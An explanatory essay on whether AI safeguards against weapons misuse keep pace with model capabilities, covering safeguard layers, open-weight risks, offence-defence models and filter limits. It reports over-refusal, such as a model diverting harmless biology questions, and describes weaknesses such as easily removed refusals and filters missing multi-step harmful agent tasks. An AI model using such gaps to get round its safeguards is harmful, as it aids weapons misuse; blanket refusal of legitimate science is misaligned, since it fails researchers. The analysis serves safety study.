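# Can safeguards against weapons information keep pace with AI? Attack, defence and the record of restricting knowledge

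## What is being guarded, and what keeping pace would mean

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text. They answer questions, write software and increasingly complete long tasks unaided. Some of what they learn about biology, chemistry and computing could help a person build a weapon, so their developers add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model or tool from helping to cause harm, such as a filter, an edit to the training data or a check on who the customer is.

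The concern has quickly become more concrete. In 2025 several large developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out, from their tests, that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the research. By August 2026 the AI company Anthropic was making a stronger claim, reporting in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". Uplift means how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet.

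### Dual-use knowledge, and the rest of a weapon

Dual-use knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and biology has many examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both cases to explain why its filters have difficulty separating good biology from bad. Computing has the same problem, since a person who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in. A request for help with such work looks much the same whoever sends it, and a safeguard often has only the text of the request to assess.

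Information is only one of the things needed to make a weapon. An attacker must also have materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. They also need people, money and some way of keeping the project going. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington, several of whom stressed that uplift depends on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge as well as on information. A background paper for the meeting attributes the failure of most past attempts by non-state groups to the complexity of the practical steps. An attacker with a good answer from a chatbot is therefore still far from having a weapon. It is uncertain how far, because models can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and the meeting's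 report warns against assuming that today's bottlenecks will last.

How much information contributes to an attack depends on the weapon. A nuclear device needs fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make. An attack on software needs little beyond a computer and know-how, so a source of know-how provides most of what the attacker needs. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. The contribution also depends on the attacker. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes diffusion, where more people gain abilities that experts already have, from amplification, where experts become more capable. A filter that stops a novice may make little difference to a state laboratory with its own virologists, and US intelligence agencies think several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical programmes.

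### The layers around a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of the large AI developers, lists about twenty kinds of safeguard and the limits of each. The safeguards around the model itself fall into six layers, roughly in the order a request reaches them.

In training-data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the data a model learns from, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. Because this happens before anyone uses the model, filtering cannot take account of who will ask or why, and removing papers that would help an attacker also removes material that teaches vaccine design. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may still work out dangerous information from harmless material. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge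 than on narrow behaviours. Removing a broad field, however, does the most harm to legitimate users. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning, but so far the results have not been robust.

Providers can also restrict who may use a model. Under managed access, they give a tool or capability only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It has since opened a similar route for life scientists, which R&D World, a trade publication, described in September 2026 as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. Such checks cover names, employers and stated purposes but cannot reveal intentions, and they tend to exclude legitimate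 users who have no institution to vouch for them.

A classifier, also called a filter, then reads the request. Classifiers are separate programs that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous, and they differ in how much they read. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an August 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the cybersecurity check on the model Claude Opus 5 covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. A probe of the model's internal activity runs on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model for judgement.

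Even so, no classifier can determine a sender's purpose, so the developer has to decide how strict to make it. A stricter classifier lets fewer dangerous requests through but causes more over-refusal, the blocking of harmless or legitimate requests. Anthropic chose a strict one for Fable 5. At launch it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. A revision in August cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked.

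If the request passes, the model may still refuse to give what the user asked for. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of good answers and good refusals, and by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. The model can consider the whole conversation, including what the user has said about the task, but it usually can't verify what the user says. The Frontier Model Forum describes this training as a change to surface behaviour that leaves the underlying capabilities as they were, so a person who gets past the refusal can still get the knowledge from the model.

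Another classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. This is an advantage over checking the request, because an innocent question can have a dangerous answer. The check requires more computation and slows the reply. It cannot take into account what the user already knows or what happens in the laboratory afterwards.

The last layer is the review of accounts after conversations end, when the developer can look for patterns over weeks that no single exchange would show. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that operate across many requests, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) covers one set of users whom the company blocked. But by then the model has already answered, and each company sees only its own customers. Outright refusals at the earlier layers can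 also hinder review. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they may push malicious users to change their approach, which makes the misuse harder to spot.

Other developers layer their defences in a similar way. For misuse in hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals, classifiers and later detection. This approach is usually called defence in depth, and its value depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three, but if all three miss the same requests, one in ten still does. The second case is plausible because the classifiers and the model work from much the same text, which can leave the user's purpose unclear. Identity checks and account review use different evidence, which may be the best reason to have them.

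### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model runs only on its developer's or a partner's servers, where the provider can monitor and block its use. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are what makes the model work.)

Most of the six layers run on the developer's server and don't come with a downloaded model. Someone who runs the model at home needs no account, leaves no log with the developer, and can leave out any classifier that came with it. The model keeps what it learned and its trained refusals, but Bengio and colleagues report that refusals are much easier to remove from open-weight models. Training-data filtering therefore matters more for these models, because a user who wants the knowledge that was filtered out has to find it and add it.

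Closed and open-weight models differ even more in how they can be repaired. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anybody install it or recall the old one. Hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. These limits don't settle whether open release is a good idea, because it also lets researchers with little money study and adapt models, and lets people keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer of an open-weight model has to judge the dangers correctly before release, whereas the developer of a closed model has some time to correct a mistake afterwards.

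### Strength, coverage and delay

Whether safeguards keep pace with the models is really three questions, and a safeguard can do well on one and badly on another.

A safeguard keeps pace in strength if it becomes harder to defeat as the capability it guards becomes more dangerous. A classifier may be twice as hard to defeat as last year's and still have fallen behind if what it protects is now worth ten times as much to an attacker. Developers test strength by red-teaming, in which authorised experts try to defeat a safeguard so that the developer can repair it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

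That is an argument about the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending, often measured by what each side must spend to succeed. Over-refusal, or blocking legitimate requests, should count among the defender's losses. Any developer can strengthen a filter by blocking more, even all of biology, but then doctors and researchers lose help with legitimate work.

Coverage concerns whether every model with the capability has a safeguard. An attacker needs only one model, so the worst-guarded model of a given ability matters more than the best-guarded. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that a company's safeguards may become obsolete if others train similar models with none. A developer can also copy a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers, and the copy does not necessarily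 inherit the safeguards. Fable 5 also has a classifier for distillation.

If the aim is delay, a safeguard keeps pace when it gives people enough time to build other defences. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the gap between the day the most advanced models can do something dangerous and the day anyone's can. She argues that the price of training the best model keeps rising, but the price of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Helping a novice make a known pathogen takes a fixed level of ability, so a restriction on it weakens every year, even if nobody makes a mistake.

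Delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. Toner, who says she is not a biosecurity specialist, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiling protective equipment. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which leaves little time to build any of these defences. Still, a safeguard that doesn't cover every model can provide a useful delay. If an unguarded model as capable as today's best appeared in three years, and governments had used those years well, the safeguard would have achieved its purpose.

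### Two opposing positions

One position is that defence advances with attack. The progress that makes models more dangerous also improves classifiers, many of which are themselves language models, and the developer of a closed model can improve its checks without users having to do anything. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The argument also applies beyond safeguards, since whoever holds the strongest model can use it against everything weaker, for instance to build software defences that withstand attackers using last year's model. Toner, who reports this argument, accepts that it works to some extent in some cases. She counts it as one good use of the buffer but denies that it justifies trying to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities altogether.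 Much depends on whether defenders get the better model first and can deploy what it produces, which a hospital with old computers may be unable to do.

The other position is that restrictions on knowledge always leak. Information is easy to copy, and a secret that several groups can work out independently lasts only until one of them publishes it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it impedes beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Nuclear weapons are an apparent counterexample. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling them took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was partly enforceable only because the weapons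 depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Anyone with a large plot of land would have come under scrutiny, and control would have become both more invasive and less effective. She still favours keeping the newest capabilities private for months or years, because a later leak leaves more time to prepare.

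## Formal models of attack and defence as both sides grow stronger

The hope that defence advances with attack and the fear that restrictions always leak both depend on what happens when attackers and defenders get better tools at the same time. A developer and the person trying to defeat its filter may well be using the same generation of AI. Scholars of war have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. Their models suggest that as both sides grow stronger, the attacker tends to benefit at first and the defender later, but the defender benefits only if it can eventually find and repair nearly every weakness.

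### From armies to a ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the classic account of the offence-defence balance in 1978, in his work on the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. He wrote that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and, separately, whether striking first gives an advantage. If defence is cheap, states can protect themselves without frightening each other.

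Jervis's own examples show how hard it is to tell which side has the advantage. Before 1914, European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analyses suggested that $20,000 missiles that could destroy $500,000 tanks had restored the defender's advantage. Later studies cast doubt on that, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgement.

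Critics concluded that nobody could measure the balance between attack and defence. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied in 1998 by defining it more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They treated the advantage of striking first separately. They argued that measuring this ratio is no harder than estimating how a war would go, which military planners already do. The balance is therefore measurable in principle, but the measurement can be no better than the planners' estimates.

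Jervis expected states to fight more often when attack is easy. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a 1997 draft paper, James Fearon argues that the historical record shows the opposite for changes in military technology and organisation. One possible reason is that easy attack makes the outcome of a war less predictable, which may put cautious leaders off starting one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because deterrence then requires large forces and any war is long and destructive. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but also shorter and less destructive. The number of wars, or of deaths in them, may therefore be a poor guide to whether offence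 or defence had the advantage.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Some older definitions treated the balance between attack and defence as a constant. On this view, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million will overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, dropped that assumption and asked how the balance changes as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good, because the attacker can go round it. Extending the wall along the whole border may double its cost, but it far more than doubles its value. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940.

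Their basic tool is a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is some measure of success, such as territory taken. Investments can be in money or in capabilities, for instance tanks or the ability to find software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from this function. Ratio-for-success fixes a level of success, S*, and divides the defender's investment by the least that the attacker must invest to reach it:

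R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

Success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio of investments instead. It gives the attacker's expected success when the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker:

F(D/R*, D)

A higher value on either measure means an easier attack, so growth in D favours offence if the value rises and defence if it falls.

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can attack any of several points along a front. The defender does not know which points will be attacked, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, up to the largest force that can usefully fit at each. Because defenders fight from cover, the attacker must outnumber them at those points to break through.

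In their charts, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume ten points of attack and a required attacker-to-defender ratio of two to one. One unit of force is the most that a single point can hold. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to one point, which is defended by a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 of a unit breaks through. The amount that breaks through is 1.2 units when each side has two, 0.8 when each has four, and zero when each has five, because the defender then has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot mass more than one unit at any of them. The Normandy landings of 1944 had some of these features. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops thinly, and at one beach the landing force was already running into congestion.

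In the software model the attacker wants zero days, meaning flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a system has N flaws, the two sides' discoveries are random and unrelated, and nobody introduces new flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The number of zero days the attacker can expect is then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

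The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days. With five units each it expects 2.5, the maximum, and with ten each it expects none. The effort the attacker needs to expect one zero day, relative to the defender's effort, is also lowest when the defender uses five units. The attacker then needs only two. Against nine units it needs ten, and against more than nine no amount of effort is enough.

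Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they give four conditions that together produce it:

- A fully defended point yields almost nothing to the attacker.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker has much better coverage of at least one point than the defender.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

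Missile defence is probably an exception to this pattern. A warship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Suppose both sides fire the same number of missiles, each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. On average, five of ten missiles would then hit the ship, and fifty of a hundred, so growth on both sides only helps the attacker. A filter that caught a fixed share of dangerous requests would have the same weakness against someone who could keep trying. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result does not settle whether growth would favour attack or defence in biology.

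### An illustration with ten flaws

A simplified example turns the software model into odds. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real program. Software has ten flaws. Each side finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the other side and of the other flaws, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender missed. For any single flaw the chance of that is p(1 − p), so the attacker's chance of success is

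1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

When both sides search badly, at p = 0.01, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time because it rarely finds anything. At p = 0.5, each side finds about half the flaws, but the attacker usually finds at least one that the defender missed, so it succeeds 94% of the time. At p = 0.99, the attacker's success rate falls back to about 10% because the defender misses almost nothing.

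If the defender repairs only a share s of the flaws it finds, a flaw stays open with probability 1 − sp instead of 1 − p, so p(1 − sp) replaces p(1 − p) in the formula.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (p) | Attacker succeeds if the defender repairs all it finds | ... repairs 90% | ... repairs 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% | 99.6% |
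| 0.9 | 61% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 68% | over 99.9% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, both sides know about almost every flaw, but the defender has left about seven of the ten open, so the attacker almost always succeeds. Even a defender who repairs 90% of what it finds leaves about one flaw open, and an attacker who searches this well will usually find it. The attacker's chance of success peaks at p = 1/(2s). If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, the attacker's chance keeps rising until search is perfect, so every improvement in their shared tools helps the attacker.

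### What the defender's advantage depends on

The turn towards defence needs a finite set of weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied this condition for AI systems. In their model, a defender tests a system in rounds and repairs what it finds. There are N possible attacks, and in every round the defender finds each unresolved one with probability at least ε. If repairs work and later updates never undo them, the defender eventually blocks every attack with probability 1. The chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

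Under this bound, the number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of possible attacks. With a thousand possible attacks and a 1% chance of discovering each in a round, about 1,150 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that none is left. A million possible attacks need only about 1,840 rounds. But if the chance of discovery falls to 0.1%, a thousand attacks need about 11,500 rounds. A few weaknesses that testers rarely find can therefore delay the defender more than a huge number that they find easily.

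The set of possible attacks grows when a model accepts longer conversations or gains access to new tools, and if it keeps growing, the defender may never finish. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender still closes any particular attack eventually, but some other attack may be open at every moment, and an attacker needs only one. The requirement that repairs last is also hard to meet, since further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. AI may also keep adding to the possible attacks on ordinary software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which builds on Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, cites researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably mean more products to defend, and more complex ones. Lohn adds that AI may also help people design software with fewer weaknesses.

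The model also assumes that both sides search equally well, but defenders can easily fall behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI tools lack standard quality checks, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors that need reliability. Attackers do not face this obstacle. In the ten-flaw illustration with full repair, if the attacker finds 90% of flaws and a slower defender finds 50%, the attacker succeeds 99.7% of the time, compared with 61% if both find 90%.

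Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automation might also lead attackers and defenders to find more of the same flaws, since highly optimised tools may differ less in what they find than people searching in their own ways. This would favour the defender, because if both sides ran the same tool and found the same flaws, a defender who repaired them all in time would leave the attacker none to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore judge the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

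The assumption of fast and complete repair looks the weakest. In an AI cyber challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Again as an illustration, if an attacker had a 77% chance of finding each of ten flaws and the defender had a 61% chance of patching each one, the attacker would find at least one unpatched flaw about 97% of the time.

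Writing a patch is also only part of fixing a flaw. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) lists staff, tools, vendors' release cycles, testing and business constraints among the limits on how fast an organisation can fix flaws. AI does not speed all of these up equally. The paper's simulation uses synthetic data, so it supports the general pattern but does not give real-world probabilities.

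*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) includes the speed of attack and defence in its model. Flaws appear over time, and the defender must discover each one and then work through a queue of repairs. Meanwhile, attackers who exploit a flaw attract others to it. The expected number of attacks on a flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the repair team's spare capacity. Spare capacity is the rate at which the team can make repairs minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. With a fixed budget, the defender does best to make the discovery rate equal to the spare capacity.

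In one of their numerical examples, AI improves attack and defence by the same factor. Repair keeps up but discovery doesn't, and the expected number of attacks becomes infinite. This can happen because growth in the number of attackers is the rate at which they arrive minus the rate at which they leave, and that difference can increase by a larger factor than either rate. For example, if attackers arrive at a rate of 3 and leave at a rate of 2, growth is 1, and a defender who discovers flaws at a rate of 1.5 stays ahead. If AI doubles the rates of arrival and discovery but not the rate of departure, growth rises to 4 and discovery only to 3.

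The average is infinite because rare flaws that stay open for a very long time dominate it, not because every flaw attracts endless attacks. The result also depends on attackers continuing to attract others. In a second version of the model, attackers' interest fades and the average stays finite. Still, Cosandal and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that equal progress leaves everyone as safe as before.

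The ten-flaw illustration is unfair to the defender in one respect, because it lets the attacker win with a single flaw. Real attacks often take several steps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that each step gives the defender a chance to notice. If an attacker had to get through three separate systems, each with ten flaws, its chance of success would fall from 61% to 23% at p = 0.1, but it would still be 84% at p = 0.5.

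Repair plays a larger part in some fields than in others, so Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe treat it as central to whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders.

### Does the balance change at all?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence, because earlier technologies did not. He points out that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no visible effect on biological attacks. His main evidence is a chart of deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though people fought with swords and horses in 1640 and with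 tanks and aircraft in 1940.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold what it conquers and a hacker has to protect its own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier may not change the balance of power much. He later added that defenders adapt. If cheap drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than losing its carriers, so the destruction a new weapon makes possible is only an upper limit on the harm it does.

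The explanation fits states better than it fits the people AI safeguards are meant to stop. A small group planning a single attack has little territory to hold and may not care what happens afterwards. The evidence from genome sequencing is also thin, since sequencing has been cheap for only a short part of the period and reading a genome is far from making a weapon.

The chart of war deaths has drawn the most criticism. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, argues that deaths do not measure the balance. The balance usually describes a particular pair of opponents, and a strong defence can make a war longer and deadlier, as it did in the First World War. Territory may be a better guide if easy attack lets strong states absorb weak ones, and control of land has clearly become more concentrated. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now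 control about 30% of the world's land, a far larger share than any four political units could have held in the distant past.

O'Keefe also agrees with an earlier critic that the chart's logarithmic scale hides large changes. Each step up the scale multiplies the number by ten, so a rise from 1 death per 100,000 people to 100 is only two steps. The lack of a long-run trend is still real and interesting, as he accepts, but the swings in the death rate would have mattered a great deal to people living through them.

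The worst wars have also become deadlier. O'Keefe reads the chart as showing that no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, while several in each later century did. One reader offered another explanation, which O'Keefe called a good point: early wars could be just as destructive for the countries involved, but they were local. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world's death rate, while the two world wars involved much of the planet at once.

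Other accounts of military history find that the balance between attack and defence shifts more than Tabarrok suggests. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes the balance as constantly shifting because of social, economic and political changes as well as technology. Tabarrok's distrust of confident predictions has better support. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, acknowledge that forecasts of changes in the balance have often failed.

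Long-run stability would offer only limited reassurance. O'Keefe, who is mainly concerned with conflict between people and a hostile AI, points out that a temporary advantage can be enough. A society conquered by its neighbour gains nothing if the balance later swings back. In the ten-flaw illustration, the attacker's chance of success similarly rises from about 10% at one end of the range to 94% in the middle, then falls back to about 10% at the other end.

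A head start for defenders could avoid that middle stretch. Suppose both sides begin by finding 10% of flaws, and the defender, who repairs every flaw it finds, gets a tool that finds 90% before the attacker does. The attacker's chance falls from 61% to about 10%. If the attacker then gets the same tool, its chance returns to 61%, but if the defender has improved to 99% by then, the chance is only about 9%. The risk never comes near 94%, but the defender has to keep its lead and finish its repairs before the attacker catches up.

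## When knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, and what this means for filters

A head start helps defenders only if they can use the time to fix a weakness. They usually can in software, but may not be able to with a new virus or a nuclear bomb. In those cases, the same knowledge can be worth far more to an attacker than to a defender. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked what determines which side gains more when researchers publish. They were considering scientific papers, but a developer who puts a filter on a model faces much the same choice about each answer.

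### Who gains from a published discovery

The background to their work was a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on that field. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code, arguing that attackers could build their own and defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about a month that is often enough when disclosing a software flaw.

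Shevlane and Dafoe examined the assumptions behind these arguments. Publication matters less if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from each other anyway, or if they cannot use it, either because they don't follow the research or because they lack the money, equipment or other know-how that the method demands. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to apply a result but not to find it. This zone extends to many very able people if only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, and to people with hardly any skill if the result comes as a finished tool.

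Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count, and that researchers should instead ask what decision they want the whole field to make.

As with attackers, how much knowledge helps defenders depends on whether they would have learned it anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on how many people will look for a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, but replacing a type of lock requires going to every door.

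### Why software is a poor guide

Knowledge of software flaws favours defenders on nearly all these points. The flaws are plentiful, so attackers will probably find some without help. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Many organisations take longer to install the patch, but it is available to them.

In other fields, publishing research may help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. There was no simple and fully effective fix short of replacing the system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so research that helped people make such a virus would do little for defenders. The imbalance is even greater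 in nuclear engineering. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped either country build better shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against treating a conclusion about software, that disclosure helps defenders, as a general rule. They tentatively argue that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people will not stop recognising each other by voice. Their analysis deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

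Much of this also applies to filters. Blocking facts that are in any textbook does little good, and filters matter most for people in the Goldilocks zone. A capable model probably widens that zone, because it can explain a paper to someone who could not have understood it alone. Unlike a journal, a developer can also answer one person and refuse another, or change the rules later.

The developer of a closed model can repair its filter, but nobody can recall an answer that has already got out, and that answer may contain knowledge of a pathogen.

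### Better models, better filters

The optimistic argument is that judging whether a biology question is dangerous takes knowledge of biology, so a model that knows more should judge better. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, provides some evidence for this. Within one family of filters, those built on larger models consistently detected more unsafe content. More training data also seemed to help. Of two filters built on the same model, the one trained on 2.8 million examples outperformed the one trained on 1.19 million.

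*GLiGuard* (2026), however, describes a small filter that beat several much larger ones and came within 1.4 points of the best. Its explanation is that good data, training methods and specialisation matter more than scale.

Stronger models also let developers change a filter's rules faster. Traditional filters learn from thousands of labelled examples, without access to the policy they are supposed to enforce. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents filters that take a written policy as input and reason about whether a text breaks it, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining the filter. OpenAI adds that a traditional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

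Filters also need much less computing than they used to. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version increased computing by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. The newer one increases computing by about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless questions during a month of real use. Most of the saving comes from using a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little computing, to select what a stronger filter reads, as in Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity check. Because the probe draws on the model, the filter might improve automatically when the model does.

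Another approach focuses less on who is asking and more on what the answer would contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a method OpenAI used in GPT-5, calls refusals based on apparent intent brittle, especially in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI instead trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a general explanation where full detail would be dangerous. A more knowledgeable model should be better at judging how much detail is safe, but it is difficult to check that it has judged correctly. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested automated judges of what remained in an answer, and none that scored all the criteria together met the standards set in advance.

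### Speed, context and intent

A filter has to be fast and use little computing, because it runs on traffic that is almost entirely harmless and users will not wait long for a reply. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning. Even so, it found this checking too slow and compute-intensive to run on everything, so it uses smaller filters to select what the reasoning model checks. Anything those filters miss never reaches the reasoning model.

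OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the July 2025 safety report for a model that carries out tasks on the web, gives figures for such a pair of filters. The first, which only has to recognise biology, caught 96% of biology content, and 74% of what it flagged was biology. The second, a reasoning model, caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set of examples, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking some safe uses.

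Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The result means that such filters can't be guaranteed to work for every model, but it doesn't show that filters for today's models must fail. It concerns filters without full access to the model's internals, so it may not apply to checks that read them, such as Anthropic's.

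Lack of context may limit filters more than lack of computing power. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* points out that most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of giving no help. The same difficulty arises when a model carries out long tasks on a computer. In *AgentHazard* (2026), filters flagged at most 5% of harmful tasks when they read only the first step, and the best flagged 27% after reading every step. Three versions of one filter did about equally badly, though the largest had more than ten times the parameters of the smallest, which suggests that the problem was their training rather than their size.

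Intent is even harder for filters to judge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on its biology, so models refused legitimate work and missed some real hazards. A filter that understood biology better could correct much of that, but it still couldn't tell an honest researcher from a dishonest one if both asked the same question in the same words.

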